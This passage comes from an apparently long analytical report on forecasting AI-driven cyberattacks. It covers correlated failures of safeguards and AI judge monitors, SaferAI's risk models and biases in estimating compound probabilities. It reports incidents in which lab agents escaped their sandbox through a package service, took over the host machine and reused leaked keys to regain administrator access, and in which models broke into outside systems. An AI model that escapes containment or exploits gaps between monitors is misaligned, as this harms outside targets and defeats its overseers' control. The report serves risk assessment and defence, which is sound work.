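| They are independent | 0.01% |
| They share a common cause, as in the example | 2.05% |
| They always occur together (upper bound) | 10% |

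The chain rule gives the same 2%. The first condition has a probability of 10%. If it holds, the chance that the run is a cyber evaluation rises from 5% to 40%, which raises the probability of the second condition from 10% to 36%. If the first two hold, the third has a probability of 72%, and if all three hold, the fourth has a probability of 79%.

About 99.9% of the coincidences happen in the cyber evaluations. In the other runs, the four conditions coincide about once in 63,000 runs. An average over all the laboratory's runs therefore describes neither type well.

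The numbers are invented, but laboratories make decisions like this. To measure the most that a model can do, OpenAI chooses a capable model, gives it a hacking task and runs it without the production classifiers. The agents in July 2026 also lacked the system prompts and the automatic review system that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran the review system on some of the July transcripts, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. All three safeguards were missing for the same reason, so multiplying their separate failure rates would not have given a useful estimate of the risk.

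Reach fits the example less well. OpenAI gave many of its research runs, not only the hacking tests, access to the package service. The flaws in Hugging Face's software didn't depend on OpenAI's decision. A common cause inside a laboratory can link the conditions the laboratory controls, but it doesn't weaken the defences of an outside target.

### When one condition brings about another

Two conditions can also occur together because one helps cause the other. An agent whose task is blocked may look for a network route, and then for weaknesses in the systems it reaches. Its aim makes it more likely to find both, but multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent.

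Nuclear engineers make the same distinction. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) reserves the term "common cause event" for failures that result directly from a shared cause. If one component's failure causes another's, the analyst should normally include that link explicitly in the system model.

The July incident contains several such links. On 9 July, an agent took control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to get online, but OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent then got out through the package service. A refusal like this stops an agent that gives up, but a persistent one may try again. The probability of reach therefore depends on how long the agent keeps trying, which depends partly on its task.

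One group of agents can also create a condition that another group needs. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

A researcher can separate direct causation from a common cause by holding the common cause fixed. If the conditions still occur together among runs that all result from the same decision, that decision can't be the whole explanation. The ExploitGym runs allow a rough check because all the agents were taking the same hacking test with the classifiers off. An unsolved task was still about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the message board, and the decision to hold the test can't account for that ratio.

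A second invented example shows the effect on the arithmetic. Suppose 20% of the tasks in a hacking test are blocked. Agents find a route out in 10% of the runs with blocked tasks and in 0.5% of the others. Overall, they find one in 2.4% of runs:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.024

Multiplying 20% by 2.4% implies that a blocked task and a route out coincide in 0.48% of runs, but the true figure is 2%. Even within one type of run, the product can be about a quarter of the true figure. The four-condition example assumed that the conditions were independent within the cyber evaluations. If a blocked task also led agents to search for a route out in those evaluations, the joint probability would be higher than 2%.

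### Conditions that keep each other apart

Dependence between the conditions can also make an attack less likely than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose a laboratory removes its classifiers in 10% of runs, and agents have a route out in 10% of runs. The product is 1%. But if the laboratory removes classifiers only inside stronger sandboxes, where 1% of runs have a route out, both conditions hold in 0.1% of all runs. The overall share of runs with a route out can still be 10% if about 11% of the other runs have one.

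OpenAI has isolated runs in the affected research environment more tightly since July. It required a stronger type of sandbox for all of them and at first blocked all their outgoing network access. It now decides case by case which work may resume, with network limits and added monitoring. If the runs with the fewest classifiers get the tightest isolation, a run will both lack safeguards and be able to reach outside systems less often than multiplying the two probabilities would suggest.

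Isolation helps only as long as it works. In the tests where Claude broke into real companies, the usual safeguards were off, and the internet connection was open only because of a misconfiguration. The plan would have kept these two conditions apart, so an estimate based on it would have put the chance of them occurring together far too low.

### How engineers calculate shared failure

Reliability engineers use a fault tree to find minimal cut sets. These are the smallest combinations of basic events, such as a broken component, that are enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree.

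Suppose a classifier and a monitor can each block a harmful action. The action gets through only if both fail, so a simple fault tree has one cut set with two members, classifier failure and monitor failure. But suppose both need the same logging service. Its failure is a cut set on its own, because it disables both safeguards. If the service is down 0.5% of the time, the action gets through at least 0.5% of the time, however reliable the two safeguards are otherwise.

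Analysts can't list every shared cause in this way. Two safeguards may have the same design error, or the same employee may have configured both incorrectly. In practice, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats common-cause failures as important dependencies whose mechanisms don't appear explicitly in the tree. Analysts add a basic event to represent these dependencies together, and then need a probability for that event.

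The simplest way to get one is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes which disable the whole group at once. The rest comes from independent failures. If two safeguards each fail with a small probability Q, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and beta is 0.1, a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared, so both fail from a shared cause 0.1% of the time. Each also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these independent failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. Both safeguards therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were fully independent. Shared causes account for about nine-tenths of these joint failures.

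A third safeguard of the same kind reduces the joint failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because the shared cause disables all three. If the safeguards were independent, the third would reduce the rate by a factor of 100.

The model is deliberately crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in the group. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that in some cases its results are reasonably accurate and only slightly pessimistic for up to about three or four components, but that it generally overstates the risk for larger groups. More detailed models allow a shared cause to disable only some components.

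### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and asked which of seven general problems could defeat each one. They did this because the chance of every safeguard failing at once depends on how closely the failures are related. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

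Three of the techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five problems. These include a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, and good behaviour failing to carry over from training to new situations. The two techniques that rely on AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems.

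Other combinations of safety methods look better in theory. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and avoids several problems that debate doesn't. Together they cover nearly every problem except getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

This analysis relies on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. We can't calculate a beta factor from a list of shared weaknesses, because nobody knows how often each problem will occur. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, which Dung and Mai consider promising partly because it works differently from training.

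Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards that check an agent's actions before it carries them out fail together. The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a fixed set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges. The table shows, for two typical pairs of safeguards, how often both missed the same action that they should have stopped.

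| Pair of safeguards | Separate miss rates | Product | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Fitting the beta-factor model to their results gives a beta of about 0.46, far above the 0.1 in the example with two safeguards. The rate at which the rules and the judge both missed an action was close to the product of their separate miss rates.

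Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. For safeguards with equal miss rates, this is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the separate one. For the two judges:

log(0.052) / log(0.105) ≈ 1.3

Two judges were therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Four were equivalent to about 1.7 when Yang counted an action as stopped only if a judge blocked it outright rather than referring it to a human. Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from another vendor, whose answers Yang could trace to a known model version, overlapped with the others almost as much as judges from the same company did with each other.

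The good result for rules is less secure because it rests on seven joint misses, and Yang's formal tests could not establish that the rules and the judges were independent. The study also had no attacker adapting to the safeguards. A safeguard that fails independently of the others can still fail too often to be much use. On a group of cases that the rules weren't designed for, they missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked.

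A safeguard's separate score also doesn't reliably show how much it adds to the other safeguards. An extra package of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but it caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Judges probably miss some of the same actions because those actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how difficulty is measured and how referrals are counted. The joint miss rate matters more to a forecaster than its cause, because an action gets through whether the judges share a bias or the case is hard.

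*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a related concern about companies that use similar models to write, review and test their software. It cites a repeat of a well-known experiment in which separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the repeat, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions using 23 models and three programming languages, and the researchers again found substantial shared failure. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. If that holds for monitors, better models could each miss fewer attacks but have a larger share of their misses in common.

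After the July incident, OpenAI called for overlapping controls that are independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. Yang's results suggest that adding another language model as a judge is a weak way to achieve that independence.

### Can anyone estimate dependence from so few events?

A sceptic can object that this replaces a simple assumption with numbers that nobody has. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. Describing how often each combination occurs takes 63 numbers, because the 64 probabilities must add up to one. Six of those numbers can be the separate probabilities, and the other 57 describe how the conditions depend on each other. A handful of incidents is too little data to estimate those 57, especially when hundreds of agents in one incident amount to little more than a single observation.

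The shortage of data is real, but it doesn't favour multiplication. Assuming independence also fixes all 57 numbers, at values that the July incident and Yang's measurements give good reason to doubt. Murray and colleagues note a similar problem in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), where simple ways of combining probabilities often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

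Nuclear engineers have faced the same shortage for decades. Suppose their records show 18 failures of a single component and one failure of a pair. If the operators always test both components together, the estimated beta is 2/20, or 0.10. If they test one at a time, and check the second only if the first has failed, the estimate is 1/19, or about 0.05. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that records often don't show which method a plant used, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about two. Ignoring shared failure produced a larger error, a factor of 11, in the example with two safeguards.

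Engineers also pool their data. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides general starting estimates of how often failures involve one, two or more components, which analysts can update with evidence about the equipment they are studying. No comparable record exists for AI safeguards, and a beta factor estimated from pumps and valves would be a poor substitute.

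Some of the missing numbers can be measured without any attacks. For example, a laboratory can count how many of its runs had both classifiers off and an open internet connection. A single such count also tightens the Fréchet bounds. If four conditions each hold in 10% of runs, all four could coincide in at most 10%. If two of them coincide in only 0.5% of runs, that upper limit falls to 0.5%, without any assumption about the other two conditions.

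Where there are no counts, an estimator can combine bounds with scenarios. The 2% figure in the four-condition example relied on the conditions being independent within the cyber evaluations. Without that assumption, four conditions that each hold in 80% of the evaluations must still all hold together in at least 20% of them, because 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2. Evaluations make up 5% of all runs, so the overall joint probability is at least 1%, or 100 times the product of the separate probabilities.

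The scenario is still open to challenge because the 5% and 80% are guesses. If only 1% of runs were cyber evaluations, the minimum would fall to 0.2%, which is 20 times the product. If each condition held in only 70% of the evaluations, the minimum would be zero, because 4 × 0.7 − 3 is negative. The estimate would then depend again on how the conditions are related inside the evaluations.

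## How is the probability estimated when a person launches the attack?

For a launched attack, analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The chance of success has fewer uncertain parts than for an unordered attack, because the attacker settles two of the six preconditions in advance. They supply the aim, and they can pick a model whose safeguards are missing or easy to get around. Four conditions remain:

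P(success) = P(capability) × P(reach given capability) × P(opening given both) × P(time given all three)

Suppose the probability is 5% when a person launches the attack. An agent that nobody ordered to attack might have the same 5% chance once it had a suitable aim and no effective safeguards. If it has such an aim in 1% of runs, and lacks safeguards in 10% of those, its chance per run is 0.005%, a thousand times lower. These figures alone don't show which kind of attack happens more often, because the 5% is a share of deliberate attempts and the 0.005% is a share of all runs.

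A person's order also makes an agent that meets all the conditions likely to attack, though the model may refuse or lose track of the task.

### Choosing a model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The risk models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities. Attackers might get this access by circumventing a commercial model's safeguards, or by modifying an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

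Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model would multiply the risk by the probability of getting such access. They left this factor out because even the most advanced models were prone to jailbreaking, in which a user's prompts defeat a model's safeguards.

Access and capability are linked, because the model that is easiest to misuse may not be the best hacker. Suppose a commercial model would succeed in 40% of attempts, but the attacker has only a 30% chance of defeating its safeguards. An open-weight model with no safeguards would succeed in 15%. An attacker who tries the commercial model first and falls back on the other has a 22.5% chance:

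0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.225

Perfect safeguards on the commercial model would reduce this only to 15%, so the benefit of one company's safeguards depends on how capable the alternatives are.

### How much did people still do?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two attacks, both launched by people, that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In the earlier one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave the agent preferences and a cover story. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes. Even so, Jackson and colleagues describe people as heavily involved in directing the operation.

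The later case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, was an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group known as GTG-1002. Its targets included government agencies and technology companies. AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations, including finding flaws, moving through networks and extracting data. This percentage doesn't measure how important each operation was, so a few human decisions could still have determined whether the campaign succeeded.

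According to ITPro, Google described a quicker operation in which an attacker took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The AI managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose.

On 16 November 2026, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watches for patches to widely used software. It works out which flaw a patch repairs, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. It uses several agents, which run on both leading commercial models and models hosted on the attackers' own machines.

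People still had to set this up. A configuration file had instructions in Russian on where to enter the keys that give access to AI services. Data from victims also pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests somebody had chosen the targets.

| Case | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Gave preferences and a cover story, and helped direct the operation | Scanned, broke in, stole data and wrote ransom notes |
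| GTG-1002 espionage | The remaining 10–20% of tactical operations | 80–90% of tactical operations |
| Credential harvesting | Supplied a prompt and written instructions | Planned, built and ran the campaign |
| exploit_agent | Set up the system and apparently chose the targets | Identified patched flaws, wrote exploits and ran them |

Google's report claims a first in attackers' use of AI "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", as quoted in NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*. This claim is narrower than some headlines suggest. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords after a break-in, but their presence doesn't show that an agent ran them unaided. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks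 Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

It is also unclear how well exploit_agent worked. The server contained stolen data, but NDTV points out that Google has not tied the theft to any exploit the system wrote. Google has not published the number of victims or attempts either, so there is no way to calculate a success rate.

Attempts and successes need separate estimates because automation can multiply the number of attempts while lowering the share that succeed. For example, after two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were probably written by AI.

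These attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers still pursue "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Speed helps them meet the precondition of time. TechRadar reports that in the PaperCut campaign, an attacker who had probably used AI tools went from initial access to control of a network within minutes. But Google also found that such tools are noisy, which gives defenders more chances to detect them.

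### Four factors and nine scenarios

SaferAI's models convert these pieces into a yearly sum of money. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that have historically been common and that they expected AI to make a difference to, and dropped unrealistic or duplicate combinations. Attackers are ranked by operational capacity (OC), from OC1, amateur hackers, to OC5, the most cyber-capable states on their highest-priority operations. The last column compares the estimated risk when attackers use the best AI of October 2025 with a baseline in which AI gives them no significant help.

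| Attacker | Attack | Risk with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, with the largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased credentials | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing credentials to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
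| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

The models cover any attack in which AI helps, including attacks where a person chooses every step, so their estimates apply to a broader category than autonomous attacks.

SaferAI estimates an attack's probability of success by splitting the attack into stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists 14 tactics, or objectives, such as gaining initial access, moving to other machines and extracting data. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would clearly defeat the whole attack.

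Within a tactic, the attacker may need several techniques or just one, as in an attack tree. SaferAI adds a third case, in which one technique is enough but the attacker can try only one. Suppose two independent techniques have success rates of 30% and 20%. An attacker who can try both has a 44% chance that at least one works. An attacker with time for only one has a 30% or 20% chance, depending on which one they pick.

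Murray and colleagues considered building whole attack trees but decided against it because a tree describes one particular network, which can't represent every company in a category. Data on individual networks are also sparse, and a detailed tree could need more expert estimates than anyone could collect. Stages are less detailed than a tree but apply to many targets.

### From stage to stage

Each stage's probability depends on success at the previous stage and on how capable the AI is. With sᵢ for success at stage i and B for the AI's score on a benchmark (a standard test), the formula is:

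P(success) = P(s₁ given B) × P(s₂ given s₁ and B) × … × P(sₙ given sₙ₋₁ and B)

The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The estimator judges what value each factor would have if an AI could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

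The next example uses invented numbers for a four-stage ransomware attack. Each percentage after the first assumes that the attacker has completed the previous stage.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain initial access | 20% | 30% |
| Run malicious code | 60% | 70% |
| Move to other machines | 50% | 60% |
| Encrypt the data | 50% | 60% |
| Probability of success | 3.0% | 7.56% |
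| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 40 | 50 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $30 million | $113 million |

The expected damage in the example almost quadruples, although no factor except the overall probability of success grows by more than half. That probability is 2.52 times as high, which Murray and colleagues call efficacy uplift. The number of attempts is 1.5 times as high, which they call volume uplift. Multiplying 2.52 by 1.5 gives the total increase of 3.78 times.

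SaferAI's formula simplifies the full chain rule by conditioning each stage only on the one immediately before it, rather than on all the earlier ones. This is exact if completing a stage means the attacker has also completed everything before it. Otherwise, it can miss some of the dependence between stages.

Suppose half of all targets are lax and half are strict. Each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time against a lax target and 10% of the time against a strict one, independently of the other stages. All five then succeed 29.5% of the time. The shortcut of conditioning only on the previous stage gives 22.6%, because it ignores earlier successes, which are also evidence that the target is lax. Assuming the stages are independent overall, and so multiplying their five 50% success rates, gives 3.1%. The shortcut is therefore much closer than assuming independence, but it can still be too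 low.

The benchmark score also accounts for some of the dependence, since a more capable AI does better at several stages. It can't account for a common cause on the victim's side, such as a careless administrator.

### Nine experts and five invented ones

Nobody has records that link benchmark scores to success in real attacks, so SaferAI relied on expert judgement. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts first answer separately, then discuss their reasons, and then answer again. The separate first round stops a confident speaker from influencing the others' first answers.

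Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. In each of two rounds, every expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, led the discussion between the rounds.

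For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both the people and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. This helps explain why the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

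The human experts also disagreed with each other, far more about quantities than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities was greater for more capable AI. Experts who agree on an attack's chance of success may still have very different views of the total danger.

The ranges also did not reliably show who was unsure. Experts further from the group's average did not consistently give wider ranges. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, varying from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate for a factor was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

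### Combining the estimates

SaferAI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the result. It first fits a probability distribution to each expert's estimate. A computer then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values as the model requires, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

The distributions matter because an expert's best guess is often the most likely value rather than the average. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If these are 10, 20 and 120 attackers, the mean is 35. Multiplying the best guesses would use 20 instead, which would understate the expected damage.

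In each repetition, the simulation takes all its values from one expert, which preserves the link between that person's judgements. Suppose one expert expects 50 attempts with a 2% success rate, and another expects 500 with a 20% rate. They forecast one success and 100 successes respectively, with a mean of 50.5. Mixing their answers would add two combinations that neither expert proposed, each with ten successes, and lower the mean to about 30.

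### What the models found

Seven of the nine scenarios had a higher estimated risk with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates generally rose again for an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario. It was sometimes the number of attackers, sometimes the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does, but never the number of attempts per attacker.

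The two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could slow down a skilled team, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If a baseline range has a long upper tail, cutting off that tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to this.

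The GTG-1002 campaign is another reason for caution about the espionage result, because a state-sponsored group evidently thought AI was useful enough to give it most of the work. The campaign doesn't refute the estimate, since the scenario concerns the most capable states and nobody knows how the group would have done without AI.

The largest increase is for phishing, and that estimate has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on, so the estimators had to guess how well an AI that solves technical puzzles would deceive someone by email.

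Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which stages AI helps most, and hope that publishing the figures will let critics pinpoint where they disagree. The models leave out how defenders might respond to AI, and their baselines use incomplete data because failed attacks rarely become public. The "2025 AI" setting, which assumes a system that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, is now out of date.

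### Questions the network can't answer

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. A complete network specifies the probabilities at each node for every combination of values at the nodes pointing to it. The user can then enter the values they have observed and calculate the probabilities for any other node, including the probability of a cause given its effects.

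SaferAI's networks deliberately leave out what happens after a stage fails, because a single failure ends the attack. They calculate the chance that every stage succeeds using only the probability that each stage succeeds given success at the one before. For six conditions, that takes six numbers instead of the 63 in a full description.

The missing numbers matter for other questions. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of stealing a password and, if they steal it, a 60% chance of reaching a database. The chance of both is 12%. But the chance that someone who reached the database had stolen a password also depends on how often attackers reach it without one.

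| Chance of reaching the database without a password | Chance that an intruder there had stolen one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |

The probability that both events happen is 12% in every row, so a network like SaferAI's can't distinguish between them. An investigator would need the extra number, as would anyone asking how an attack might continue after one method has failed.

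### Bayesian networks as risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use fuller networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. AI companies already publish thresholds for hacking ability, but most are yes-or-no tests of capability that use vague terms such as "meaningful" assistance. The researchers would replace these tests with a probability that the risk has reached a given level, such as "high" or "intolerable".

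The network would combine test results, records of attacks and expert opinion. One way to combine them is to treat an opinion as if it were a certain number of past observations. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 20%, and the analyst gives this the weight of ten attempts. If the attack then succeeds in five of ten real attempts, the updated estimate is 35%:

(0.20 × 10 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.35

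Users could enter an observed outcome and infer its likely causes. They could also change one input to see how much the risk changes, or change several together to explore a possible future. SaferAI's incomplete networks support some of these what-if questions, such as the effect of a better benchmark score, but not inferring causes from outcomes.

This flexibility requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. When data are scarce, the answer largely reflects the experts' opinions, although Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks cope well with scarce data. They accept that there may be too little data for a complex network, and that no objective record exists to check one against. They also point out that people can't use a network to decide which risks society should tolerate.

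Jackson and colleagues present Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks that typically needs established historical data. SaferAI combines the two methods by running the simulation on a Bayesian network, with values drawn from expert judgement. The more important difference is that SaferAI has produced numerical estimates for nine scenarios, while the Berkeley proposal mainly explains how to build a network and illustrates the approach with phishing.

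### Maps of a single network

Network security specialists use a more concrete tool, the Bayesian attack graph. Its nodes are positions an intruder could gain in a particular network, such as control of a web server, and its arrows are the weaknesses that lead from one position to the next. Each arrow has a probability, which analysts often derive from public ratings of how hard the weakness is to exploit.

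Suppose an intruder can enter a company through a flaw in its web server, with a 30% chance, or through a leaked password, with a 10% chance. These chances are independent. From inside, there is a 50% chance of reaching the customer database. The chance of getting inside is 37%, so the chance of reaching the database is 18.5%:

(1 − 0.7 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.185

This calculation counts the shared last step once. The graph can also be used to work backward from an outcome to an earlier step. If an intruder has reached the database, the probability that they had successfully exploited the web server's flaw is 0.15 / 0.185, or about 81%.

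An attack graph is useful to a company that wants to know how exposed it is to a determined attacker. It is less useful for estimating how many attacks will happen in the world, because each company needs its own graph and the number of attackers has to be estimated separately. A graph built from known weaknesses also omits zero-days. The numbers on the arrows need checking against real attacks, because a rating of how easy a flaw is to exploit doesn't measure how likely somebody is to exploit it.

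### What unordered attacks need

These methods start from somebody who wants to attack. For an unordered attack, the estimator also needs the probability that an agent attacks at all when an attack would help with its task. A simple version is:

expected attacks = runs × P(an attack would help) × P(agent tries, given that) × P(success, given that it tries)

Suppose a laboratory carries out a million runs, an attack would help in 0.1% of them, and each attempt has a 3% chance of success. If agents attempt an attack in 9% of the runs where it would help, the laboratory should expect 2.7 successful attacks. If they attempt one in 0.3% of those runs, it should expect 0.09, even though their capability is the same. A thirtyfold change in propensity is plausible, since clearer instructions produced one in AISI's simulation.

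Murray and colleagues designed SaferAI's general methodology to cover loss of control over AI systems as well as misuse. Its outline, which multiplies the frequency of a triggering event by the probability of the sequence that follows and by the resulting harm, carries over to autonomous attacks. But the frequency cannot come from records of criminal activity, and scores on Cybench and BountyBench measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The assumption that attackers can defeat safeguards would also have to be dropped, because nobody is trying to defeat them for an agent that is following an ordinary task.

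A Bayesian network could include a node for propensity that depends on the task and the instructions, among other factors. Jackson and colleagues caution that the pass-or-fail scores common in AI testing are of little use for estimating how likely misaligned behaviour is, so the node would need rates from repeated runs in realistic settings.

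## How should a forecaster arrive at a number?

A forecaster should estimate the chance of an attack in two ways, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and by counting past incidents, and then find out why the answers differ. Given the 2026 record, another attack that no one ordered is very likely to happen somewhere within a year. For a single laboratory, the probability depends heavily on whether its controls lapse, so the forecaster should give a wide range.

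### Why detailed stories seem too likely

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the combination by the probability of its parts. Judging this way makes people overestimate the chance that every part will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%.

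Both biases affect estimates of AI attacks. Forecasters can easily overrate the chance that a single run ends in an attack, because the run has to meet all six preconditions. They can also easily underrate the chance of an attack over a year at a laboratory with millions of runs, because only one of them has to go wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found a plainer mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85% of the students chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The longer description can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but it sounds more like Linda.

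Training in statistics reduced the error but did not eliminate it. When students rated each description on a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates rated the longer one more probable, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Expertise in the subject helped less. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank the symptoms a patient was likely to have. In one problem, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

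A forecaster can make the same mistake about agents. "An agent escapes through a package server, finds a leaked password and breaks into a hospital" may seem more probable than "an agent breaks into a hospital", although it describes only one way for that to happen. Knowing the individual steps well may not fully correct this. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people who were given more experience with the separate events made estimates that tracked the true joint probabilities more closely but were still too high. It is safer to write down the steps and multiply their probabilities.

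### Why long chains give numbers that are too small

Writing the steps down can produce the opposite error. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to survive, each with at best a 50% chance, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Yudkowsky uses this estimate as a clear example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*.

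By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance, according to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Two more stages at 50% each would have given him 25%. Passing four stages was evidence that the forecaster had misjudged the voters, so the probabilities for the other two should have gone up. The method is weak because it gives a later stage the same chance regardless of what the forecaster learns from the earlier ones. Trump's eventual win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with that probability happen one time in 50.

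Small errors also compound. If a forecaster sets each of the seven factors for an unordered attack 20% too low, the product is 21% of the correct answer.

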